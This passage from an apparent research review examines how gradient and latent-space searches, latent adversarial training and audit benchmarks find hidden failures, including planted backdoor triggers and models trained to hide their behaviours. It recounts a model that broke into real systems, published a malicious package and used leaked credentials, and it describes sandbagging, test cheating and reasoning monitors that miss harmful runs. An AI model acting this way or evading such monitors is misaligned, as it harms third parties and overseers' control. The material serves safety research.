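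A tester therefore has to check each feature's effect, either by changing its activation and watching the output or by using a gradient. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) introduces Grad-SAE, which uses gradients from the output to identify the active features that influence it. The tester still has to run the model on the prompt, because other parts of the network may counteract the feature.

The planted triggers in ContextBench show how much the choice of target matters. Some of the models gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password. When EPO searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely, it recovered a one-token password in 5% of attempts and never recovered a longer one. Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO never found a prompt resembling those logs.

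Graham and colleagues then used labeled examples to find a direction in that model's activations that distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When EPO maximized activation along this direction, its prompts came much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. However, finding this direction required examples of the trigger.

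## Do failures found in latent space correspond to real inputs?

A search for a prompt has to end in real tokens, even when its target is an activation. A tester with white-box access can instead change the activations directly, by running the model on an ordinary prompt, adding a list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. Activations, like pixels, can change by any small amount, so the tester can follow the gradient at each step without rounding to a token. But most users can only type text, so the tester still has to check whether any text would cause the same failure.

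Some failures are also easier to reach by searching latent space than by searching inputs. For example, the model with the eight-letter password misbehaves when s = max(0, m − 7) reaches 1, where m is the number of correct letters. For most guesses, the gradient with respect to the prompt doesn't help. But the later layers respond to s, so the gradient at the layer containing s will usually point toward raising it, which brings the misbehavior closer. The tester can follow this gradient without knowing the password or that s exists.

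Adam Jermyn's 2022 essay *Latent Adversarial Training* makes this argument about a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Jermyn imagines an adversary called the Surgeon, which can change the model's internal activations and so trigger the bad behavior without solving the problem. Training should teach the model not to misbehave even when the Surgeon makes these changes.

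### The inner and outer search

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the method as a small change to ordinary adversarial training. They split the model into f, which turns an input x into activations at a chosen layer, and g, which turns those activations into an output. If y is the correct output, L the loss and θ the model's weights, training looks for

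min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

As in adversarial training on images, an inner search finds the worst change δ within the size limit ε, and an outer search adjusts the weights. The only difference is that with images, δ is added to the input before f is applied.

Casper and colleagues hope that a model trained to behave well despite bad activations will also behave well on inputs that nobody thought to test. They are not trying to protect the model from someone who can edit its activations.

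### Descriptions in place of inputs

Jermyn's method is one version of Christiano's older idea of pseudo-inputs. A pseudo-input is a description that stands in for an input nobody can write down, such as an input containing the factors of RSA-2048.

Christiano set two conditions for a useful collection of pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model behaves unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable, so a model has a simple way to comply when it is unsure.

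The conditions conflict. If the adversary has to supply exact inputs, a good model can pass, but the adversary will never find the RSA-2048 failure. If the adversary may propose "an input that makes the model misbehave", no model can pass. The limit ε on changes to the activations involves the same tradeoff, since the adversary can do nothing if ε is zero and always wins if ε is unlimited.

Evan Hubinger, who later worked on the sleeper agents, developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Hubinger's weighting of descriptions by their likelihood rests on a formula. If α is a description, the chance that the model misbehaves on an input in deployment is approximately

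max over α of P(α) × P(misbehavior | α)

Suppose an overseer thinks one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The estimated probability that such an input occurs and the model misbehaves on it is then nine in ten million. A description of inputs that would make any model fail therefore barely worsens a safe model's score if inputs matching it almost never occur.

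The true probability can't be lower than this product, but it can be much higher. If a model misbehaves in a thousand unrelated situations, each contributing a probability of one in ten million, the total is one in ten thousand. The best description of a single situation would capture only a thousandth of that. The description "any input at all" would make the formula exact, but it wouldn't help the overseer estimate the probability.

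For the proposal to work, the overseer must predict the model's behavior on inputs that the overseer cannot sample, and its probabilities must be accurate. For every sufficiently dangerous model, there must be a description that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it. Training must also be able to produce a model that the overseer would approve. Hubinger planned to build the overseer and the adversary from the model itself, with extra help, so a model with bad aims might hide its own flaws. One remedy is to use an earlier, trusted version of the model as the overseer. When it detects a problem, developers would search back through saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it.

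Latent adversarial training avoids most of these judgments, because the tester can run the model on the altered activations and see what it does. But a perturbation has no stated meaning, so nobody can look at a list of 4,096 numbers and estimate how often a prompt will produce it, as they could for a described input such as a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048.

### Training without the trigger

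Casper and colleagues tested whether the method could remove planted triggers that never appeared in the later training. They trained each model on data containing the triggers, then trained it further on clean data with latent perturbations, input perturbations, or random latent perturbations. For text, the input perturbations changed the embeddings, so none of the methods trained on adversarial prompts made of real tokens.

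The researchers tried several values of ε for each method and plotted ordinary performance against resistance to the triggers. The table compares latent and input perturbations on this tradeoff.

| Task and model | Layer perturbed | Planted triggers | Latent compared with input perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling photographs, ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Four patches, four natural features | 68% more improvement on patches, 1.5% more on natural features |
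| Spotting descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Eight mislabeled texts, each repeated 250 times | 1.0% more improvement |
| Writing replies, Llama 2 7B chat, trained on Anthropic's data | 4 of 32 | Eight keywords | Better |
| The same model, trained on the BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | The same eight keywords | Worse |

The best result is the large gain on patches, but that was on images, where gradient search already worked well. On text, the gain was tiny in one task and depended on the training data in the other. The method also took more effort to set up, because results were sensitive to the choice of layer and there was no principled way to choose ε.

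In the reply-writing experiments, all three kinds of training could leave Llama 2 more susceptible to its triggers than before, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Random perturbations did this too, so the adversarial search was not necessarily the cause. The researchers could detect the increased susceptibility only because they had the triggers. A developer without them might unknowingly pick a harmful setting.

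### Aiming at a known kind of failure

The adversary in those experiments tried to make the model wrong in any way at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific bad output ỹ instead, so the inner search became

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit on the length of δ, and chose the limits by trying several values. They changed activations only at the positions of the prompt.

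Their test used five language models from other researchers, who had trained them to give harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones, with and without perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They had no examples of the models' triggered replies, so they used a separate collection of harmful text as the target. A scoring model then rated the replies to prompts that contained the real keyword, with higher scores for safer replies. These are the results for four of the models:

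| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Training with latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, ordinary training strengthened the backdoor and resulted in a score of −12.7. Latent perturbations, combined with another team's attempts to reconstruct the keyword, raised the score to 2.4.

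This is much stronger evidence than the earlier results on text, because the training that produced the table's results never showed the models their keywords. But the backdoors did not always disappear. Model C scored 3.9 without its keyword and 0.0 with it, so the keyword still made its replies noticeably worse. The researchers also knew roughly what kind of bad behavior to look for, whereas a developer worried about an unknown behavior would have no ỹ to use as a target.

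The method also took far less computation than a defense that trains on prompts found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). On Llama 2 7B chat, Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with both latent and embedding perturbations did at least as well as that defense on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer forward and backward passes. On Llama 3 8B, GCG attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after refusal training with the perturbations. The researchers still found plainly worded prompts that got past this training.

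Training could also hide the internal switch instead of removing it. One reader of Jermyn's essay asked why a model wouldn't learn to scramble its activations so that the Surgeon couldn't find anything to change. Jermyn agreed that training pushes toward internals that are harder to attack, and hoped the result would be real robustness. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that this training seems to spread refusal over more of the model's representation than two other kinds of safety training do. That could make refusal harder to switch off, but the finding doesn't show what happens to a hidden bad behavior.

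### Predicting attacks on inputs

A latent attack could be a useful test even if its perturbations match no real input, much as engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. A model that fails easily under internal changes may also fail easily under clever prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. It measured how much different attacks raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about the subject.

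The researchers used five attacks on the input and six on the model's internals. Two of the six changed embeddings or later activations, one removed some of the weights, and three trained the model further. Each attack had to work on all the questions at once, because a separate perturbation optimized for each question could have forced the model to give the correct letter regardless of what it knew.

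Among the 65 models, attacks on embeddings and activations did better on those where the best input attack did better. The results of removing weights and of training on harmless text also predicted how well the best input attack did. When the researchers used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included internal attacks. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

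The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input-space attack that most of the team had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and only two internal attacks, removing weights and training on harmless text, still clearly predicted its success. The evidence for activation attacks is therefore weaker than the first result suggests. The 65 models are also far from independent, because nearly all are successive versions from eight training runs.

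Further training on relevant text gave a cautious estimate of the danger. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the institute's attack on 60. But this estimate may be far too high. One unlearning method cut the model's score from 70% to 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, and the best internal attack to 66%. The knowledge could evidently still be recovered from the weights, but the experiment can't show whether a better prompt would have brought it out.

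Che and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training as a defense. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that it improved an unlearning method called RMU. In the newer tests, the best attack on inputs raised the score by 8 points with plain RMU and by 7 with the latent version. The best internal attack raised it by 31 and 32 points, respectively. The two studies used different models and settings, but the benefit evidently does not appear everywhere.

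Results on refusal were less clear than those on unlearning. The researchers tested nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no reliable correlation between internal and input attacks, although internal attacks correlated well with a commercial attack that spans several messages. There seems to be no published replication of the prediction result on other model families. *TamperBench* (2026) would make a replication easier because it collects attacks, defenses and standard measurements in one toolkit, but it itself examines whether safeguards survive tampering.

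### Forcing an output from inside

The main objection to latent attacks is that a large enough perturbation can force almost any output. This is easiest to see at the last layer, where a model scores each token by multiplying the activations by a list of numbers for that token and adding the products. Let u be the difference between the lists for a forbidden token and for the model's preferred one. A perturbation δ in the direction of u raises the forbidden token's relative score by

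‖u‖ × ‖δ‖

If the forbidden token starts 5 points behind and u has length 2, any perturbation longer than 2.5 in the direction of u puts it ahead. This works even on a perfectly safe model, so it shows only that the model can print the token. Fort's 2023 experiments showed that language models can also be very sensitive to changes in activations further from the output.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering, a common latent change that adds the same vector to the activations at every token position, almost certainly produces activations that match no prompt. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations form a scattered set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has no chance of landing exactly on another one. Even if an attacker chooses the vector to match another prompt's activations at one position,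 the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem is correct but proves less than it may seem to, because a tester doesn't need a prompt that reproduces the perturbed activation exactly. Suppose real prompts can set some activation only to whole numbers, and the model misbehaves whenever the activation exceeds 4. No prompt matches a perturbation to 5.3, but a prompt that sets the activation to 5 causes the same failure.

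Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that reproduced the steered behavior in three widely used models. They tried replacing the steered activations with the nearest real tokens and putting many examples in front of the request, and neither method matched the activations. This test bears more directly on behavior, but as with any failed text search, a better one might have succeeded.

The objection also matters less for some purposes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can perturb its activations, so for that model a latent failure is already a possible misuse. In training, a perturbation that no input could cause may waste effort or slightly reduce performance, but the model can still benefit from the other perturbations. The objection matters most when a tester reports a latent failure as evidence that a model will misbehave when users can reach it only through a chat window.

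### Limits on size, layer and realism

Making ε small is the simplest way to avoid forced outputs, but it can hide real failures. One commenter on Jermyn's essay pointed out that a model might represent "I have seen the factors of RSA-2048" with a single activation that is near zero until the factors appear and then becomes very large. A Surgeon limited to small changes could not switch that activation on directly. It would have to find small changes to earlier activations that add up to the same effect, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total amount of change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones.

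The choice of layer causes a similar problem. In the password example, a tester who perturbs s needs a change of only 1. A tester who perturbs m one step earlier, on a prompt with three correct letters, sees no effect and gets a zero gradient until the change exceeds 4. Perturbing too early a layer can therefore give the tester no more guidance than searching over text, but at a layer too near the end the tester can write the output directly. Jermyn proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers and letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer. Casper and colleagues had their best results on transformers at a fairly early layer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from several layers spread through the network.

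A tester can also require that perturbed activations resemble real ones. Casper and colleagues clipped theirs to the range of values in the current batch of training examples. This rules out very large numbers but allows unrealistic combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with activations that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both real. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.4 times the radius from the center, although each number is within its normal range. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, the same construction could give a point 64 times the radius from the center.

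Grant and colleagues measured three common ways of changing activations and found that all three moved them away from their natural distribution. They argue that this can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

so even a huge change along v has no effect on that layer's output. Other changes are more misleading, because they activate pathways that ordinary activations never use. Distance from real activations is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not by itself separate real failures from false ones.

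*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which fits a curved surface to real activations and moves along it. If real activations lie on the edge of a circle, a straight line between opposite points passes through the empty center, while a path around the edge stays among real activations. The paper also describes a test that optimizes a change to produce a chosen behavior, then measures whether the resulting activations follow the surface.

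However, a tester looking for rare failures has a reason to search beyond normal activations. A trigger that appears in none of the sampled prompts may produce activations unlike any in the sample, and a strict realism check would reject them. Staying close to normal activations makes sense for Grant and colleagues, who want to explain a model's normal behavior. Testing for hidden triggers needs a looser limit, but nobody knows in advance how loose it should be.

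### Measuring the false alarm rate

Researchers could measure exactly how often latent search produces failures that no real prompt causes, using a model small enough to run on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, there are a million three-token prompts, and a computer can run them all. The researchers would list many candidate failures, such as particular two-token replies, and record which ones at least one prompt causes. They would then run a latent search for every failure on the list, at each layer and with many values of ε. To get the false alarm rate, they would take the failures that no prompt causes and calculate the share that the search still produces.

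How strongly a latent failure suggests a real one depends on how often the search produces possible failures, which some real input can cause, and how often it produces impossible ones, which no real input can. Suppose that with a loose limit it produces 95% of the possible failures and 90% of the impossible ones. A latent failure then multiplies the odds that a real input exists by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If a tighter limit produced 60% and 5%, the odds would rise twelvefold. Measuring both rates would also show whether clipping or a realism check removes more false alarms than real failures.

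Large models would need planted triggers because nobody can run every prompt on them. Researchers could plant a behavior in half of a set of models and train the others on the same prompts with ordinary replies. Alarms on the clean models would give only an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some might be real failures that nobody planted. Researchers could also measure how far each planted trigger moves the activations at every layer, and testers could use those distances to choose ε.

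To check whether a latent failure in a given model corresponds to a real input, a tester can search for text whose activations come close to the perturbed ones. Finding a prompt that causes the failure confirms that it does. If the search finds no such prompt, that is stronger evidence that none exists when the same search more often finds prompts that are known to exist.

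## How much does gradient search add when the failure is not known in advance?

Almost every search described so far started with a failure or feature chosen in advance, such as a wrong label, an exact string or a forbidden reply. Developers also worry about failures that nobody has specified precisely, such as a chatbot subtly acting against its users' interests. Gradient descent needs a loss that a program can compute, and nobody has a formula for acting against someone's interests, so the tester has to optimize a substitute and hope that it leads to the real failure.

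### Writing a failure as a loss

The simplest substitute is an exact target string. A tester worried about bad financial advice might look for prompts that make the model write "Put all your savings into one stock." The loss from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), −log p(target | prompt), is easy to compute, but it measures the probability of only one wording. Suppose one prompt gives each of 1,000 bad replies, including the target, a probability of 0.05%, so the model gives bad advice half the time. The loss for that prompt is 7.6. A second prompt gives the target a probability of 1% and otherwise leads to good advice. Its loss is 4.6, so the search ranks it higher, although it is fifty times less likely to cause the failure.

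Adding up the probabilities of all bad replies would solve this, but it requires some way to recognize a bad reply. Testers usually use a judge, a second model that scores how bad each reply is. A judge can recognize bad replies in many wordings, and testers can sometimes backpropagate through it. But an optimizer that uses only the judge's score can't distinguish the tested model's failures from the judge's mistakes, so it will find both. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and the model fails once in a million replies, random sampling produces about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

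In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to train a language model to attack a classifier that detects injuries in stories, but they had no automatic way to tell whether a story really contained an injury. So they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for text on which the two strongly disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. Often one classifier had wrongly flagged harmless text, and the attacker's examples lacked variety.

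They also give a more general reason for pessimism. If an attacking model could identify injuries in stories more accurately than the classifier, developers could use that ability to build a better classifier. This argument is weaker when the judge can check something the tested model can't, for example by running the code the model wrote.

The third option is to let the model answer, or carry out a whole task, and compute a reward from the result. This measures what the model did, but if failures are rare, nearly every attempt scores zero. Partial credit for near-failures would help, but somebody has to define a near-failure, which is hard for a failure nobody has thought of.

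### Sampled text, tool calls and long tasks

Token forcing fixes the target reply, so a single differentiable pass gives the loss. If the model instead writes its own reply, it picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities and continues from there. A slight change to the prompt's embeddings shifts those probabilities smoothly, but the token picked usually stays the same and occasionally jumps to another. The gradient of the sampled reply's score is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it was for the image defense that rounded colors.

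There is a standard way around this. If x is the prompt's embeddings, y a sampled reply and R(y) its reward, the gradient of the average reward is

∇ₓ E[R] = E[R(y) · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)]

The E stands for an average over replies. The tester samples some replies, uses backpropagation to find how x affects the log probability of each, multiplies each result by that reply's reward, and averages. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2, and increasing one input number slightly would raise that probability at a rate of 0.1. The log probability then rises at a rate of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If harmful answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, one sample in five contributes 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.1, which matches the true rate. But if none of the samples is harmful, the estimate is zero and the tester can't tell which way to change x.

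Tool calls also break the gradient path. An AI agent writes a command, an outside program runs it, and the agent reads the output, but a tester can't backpropagate through a website or another company's server. The formula above still works because it needs gradients only for the model's own choices, but each sample now requires running or simulating the tools. A simulated tool is a kind of surrogate model, so it may behave differently from the real tool.

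Long tasks also make the estimate noisier. The log probability of a transcript is a sum over its actions, so if one action decides the outcome, the others contribute only noise. If every action adds an independent error of the same size, the number of runs needed to average out the noise grows in proportion to the number of actions. The runs are also slow. A standard GCG search evaluates 256,000 prompts, which would take about 290 years if each evaluation were a ten-hour task and they ran one after another. Using many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

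### Contractors with and without a tool

The most direct measurement of how much access to a model's internals helps an open-ended search comes from the same injury project, by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt without describing an injury. A language model proposed the next sentence, and the classifier rejected it if the predicted chance of an injury was too high. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but that the classifier accepted. The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for more dangerous failures because people can easily recognize injuries without special training.

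Contractors started with a passage that contained an injury and rewrote it until the classifier's score fell below a threshold. The score covered only part of the objective, how close the passage was to getting through, so the contractor had to make sure that it still contained an injury.

The tool highlighted the tokens for which the gradient of the score was largest, to suggest where an edit would change the score most. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could ignore these suggestions and write whatever they liked.

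Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,492 passages people wrote without the tool, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 passages written with the tool. They then compared the retrained classifier with the original. The table shows the average time a contractor took to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
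| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the original classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the adversarially trained one. This gain is useful but small compared with the benefit of searching deliberately at all. Before adversarial training, the filtered system produced an injurious sentence about three times in 100,000. Someone reading its output at ten seconds per sentence would need about 90 hours to find one, while a contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of deliberate search, because contractors could write sentences that the story generator would rarely produce.

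Even the 1.5-fold speedup can't be credited entirely to gradients. Sorting the replacements required only the classifier's scores, which a tester could get without seeing inside it, and the study did not measure the effects of sorting and highlighting separately. But highlighting tokens is a weak use of a gradient. The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers used the same tool to construct more blatant injuries. So the study doesn't set a firm upper or lower limit on what gradients could add.

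Searching for failures can produce inputs that are hard to judge. In this study, two people labeling the same passage disagreed 0.39% of the time on ordinary passages and 10.2% of the time on adversarial ones, because rewriting a passage to get past the classifier often made the injury ambiguous. An automatic judge would probably have trouble with the same passages, and an automatic search would have no contractor to keep it from drifting towards them.

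Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but this improvement did not show up in random testing. Of about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those.

### Investigators who are not told what to look for

Redwood's contractors knew they were looking for injuries. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case, in which the investigator has to work out what is wrong with a model. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version flatters every user, one subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. Any of these behaviors would be hard to capture in a single target string.

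The researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess when asked. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger version also penalized confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was correct. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

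With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by removing the chat format and having the model continue raw text, while a helper model wrote many different openings and collected the results. The next best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, had the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a reply that somebody else had begun. All three are black-box tools. When the investigator had to write the inputs for these tools itself, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. So most of the improvement came from the supply of varied inputs.

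The researchers also tried five white-box tools. Two steered the model's activations. Of the other three, one showed which sparse autoencoder features were active, another decoded the model's unfinished predictions at a middle layer, and the third used a separate model to describe the activations in words. The next table shows the average change in the investigator's success rate across these tools.

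| How the behavior was planted | Concealment training | Change from ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | From 33.5% to 34.4% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average change over all 56 was almost exactly zero. But these tools only read or steered activations, and none used gradients to search for inputs, so the study is only indirect evidence about gradient search. If anything, the helper model's success suggests that better ways of generating inputs are worth having, but it doesn't show whether gradients would generate better inputs than a helper model does.

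White-box tools can still help a lot on particular models. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In the version trained on documents to behave this way and given the milder concealment training, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs when shown active features and in 14 when given descriptions of the activations, but two of the black-box tools led to 15 successes. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped expose this. When the helper tool made the model write user messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue to follow up.

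The investigator agents often failed to use good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the active features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure the tool-to-agent gap. It would matter at least as much for gradient search, whose output is often a string of odd tokens that someone still has to interpret. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

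Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model's activations. Black-box tools are not always more effective. The AuditBench paper mentions a 2025 contest in which human teams with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### A failure that took hours to develop

Chat audits like these provide little evidence about failures that develop over a long task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a hacking exercise with a fictional target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

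In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. Throughout, it mostly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment this severe. It is hard to see what loss would have helped. Many of the steps, such as registering an email account, were harmless in themselves, and the run was a failure because the systems were real. A judge might not have helped either. When Anthropic later tried monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A search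 that used such a monitor as its loss would have scored this run as safe. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

The length of the run mattered too. The researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last text in the transcript, but only 40% of the time if three more turns had followed it. A tester who tried the reminder only in a short conversation would have greatly overestimated its effect.

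The audits needed the right scenario more than a better optimizer. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two ordinary runs have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. Two newer models took such an action about 30% of the time, but always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

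Gradients could be more useful after an incident. In a saved transcript, the history is fixed text and the next harmful action is a known target string, so the tester can compute a loss in one pass without sampling or running tools. Anthropic edited such transcripts by hand and let the model continue. At one point in the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A gradient search could look for other edits that stop the model or make it more likely to go ahead, although backpropagation through a transcript that long would need a lot of memory.

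### Doubts about present audits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a formal assessment of how much danger the company's models pose, argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is low. It lists as a limitation the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

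METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

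Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Their doubt is about h, the chance that a search finds a failure if there is one, which came up in the discussion of failed text searches. If a hidden failure had a 50% chance of existing before the search, a clean result lowers that chance to 9% when h is 90%. The chance falls only to 33% when the tester thinks h is equally likely to be 90% or 10%.

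### An audit contest with gradient search

Nobody seems to have published an audit contest in which some investigators can search inputs with gradients and others cannot. The AuditBench models would be a good place to start because they are public and include smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. All investigators would have the same compute budget, and none would know the hidden behavior. One group would get ordinary chat and the best black-box tool. A second would also get a gradient search, and a third would get the same search with random numbers in place of the gradient, as in the equal-budget comparisons on known targets.

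The investigators would still need a loss. They could form a hypothesis in conversation, write a few replies that would confirm it, and search for prompts that make those replies likely. They could also look for prompts on which the suspect model differs most from the original Llama or Qwen model, which requires no hypothesis. If p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the suspect and original models give to the next token t, a common measure of the difference is

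D = Σₜ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

With only two possible tokens, D would be about 1.76 if the suspect model gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the original gave them 10% and 90%. If both models gave the same probabilities, D would be zero. Since D is differentiable, GCG could search for prompts that raise it. The search might return prompts on which the models differ for harmless reasons, and it could not reveal a failure that both models share. The method would also need a version of the model from before the behavior arose, which an outside auditor may not have.

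The contest should include models with no planted behavior, to measure how often each group reports something that isn't there. This check is especially important for gradient search, because the attempts to recover planted triggers showed that it can force bad outputs without revealing the hidden behavior. The contest would also need many runs. With 16 runs on each of 56 models, two groups could differ by almost five percentage points by chance, even if every run were independent, which runs on the same model are not.

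The most interesting results would be behaviors that appear only in a narrow context. If the group with real gradients found more of these than the group with random numbers, gradients would be helping to find failures that nobody had specified. In a separate round, investigators could start from saved transcripts of long tasks, only some of which ended in a harmful action, and try to find what would make the model take such an action next.
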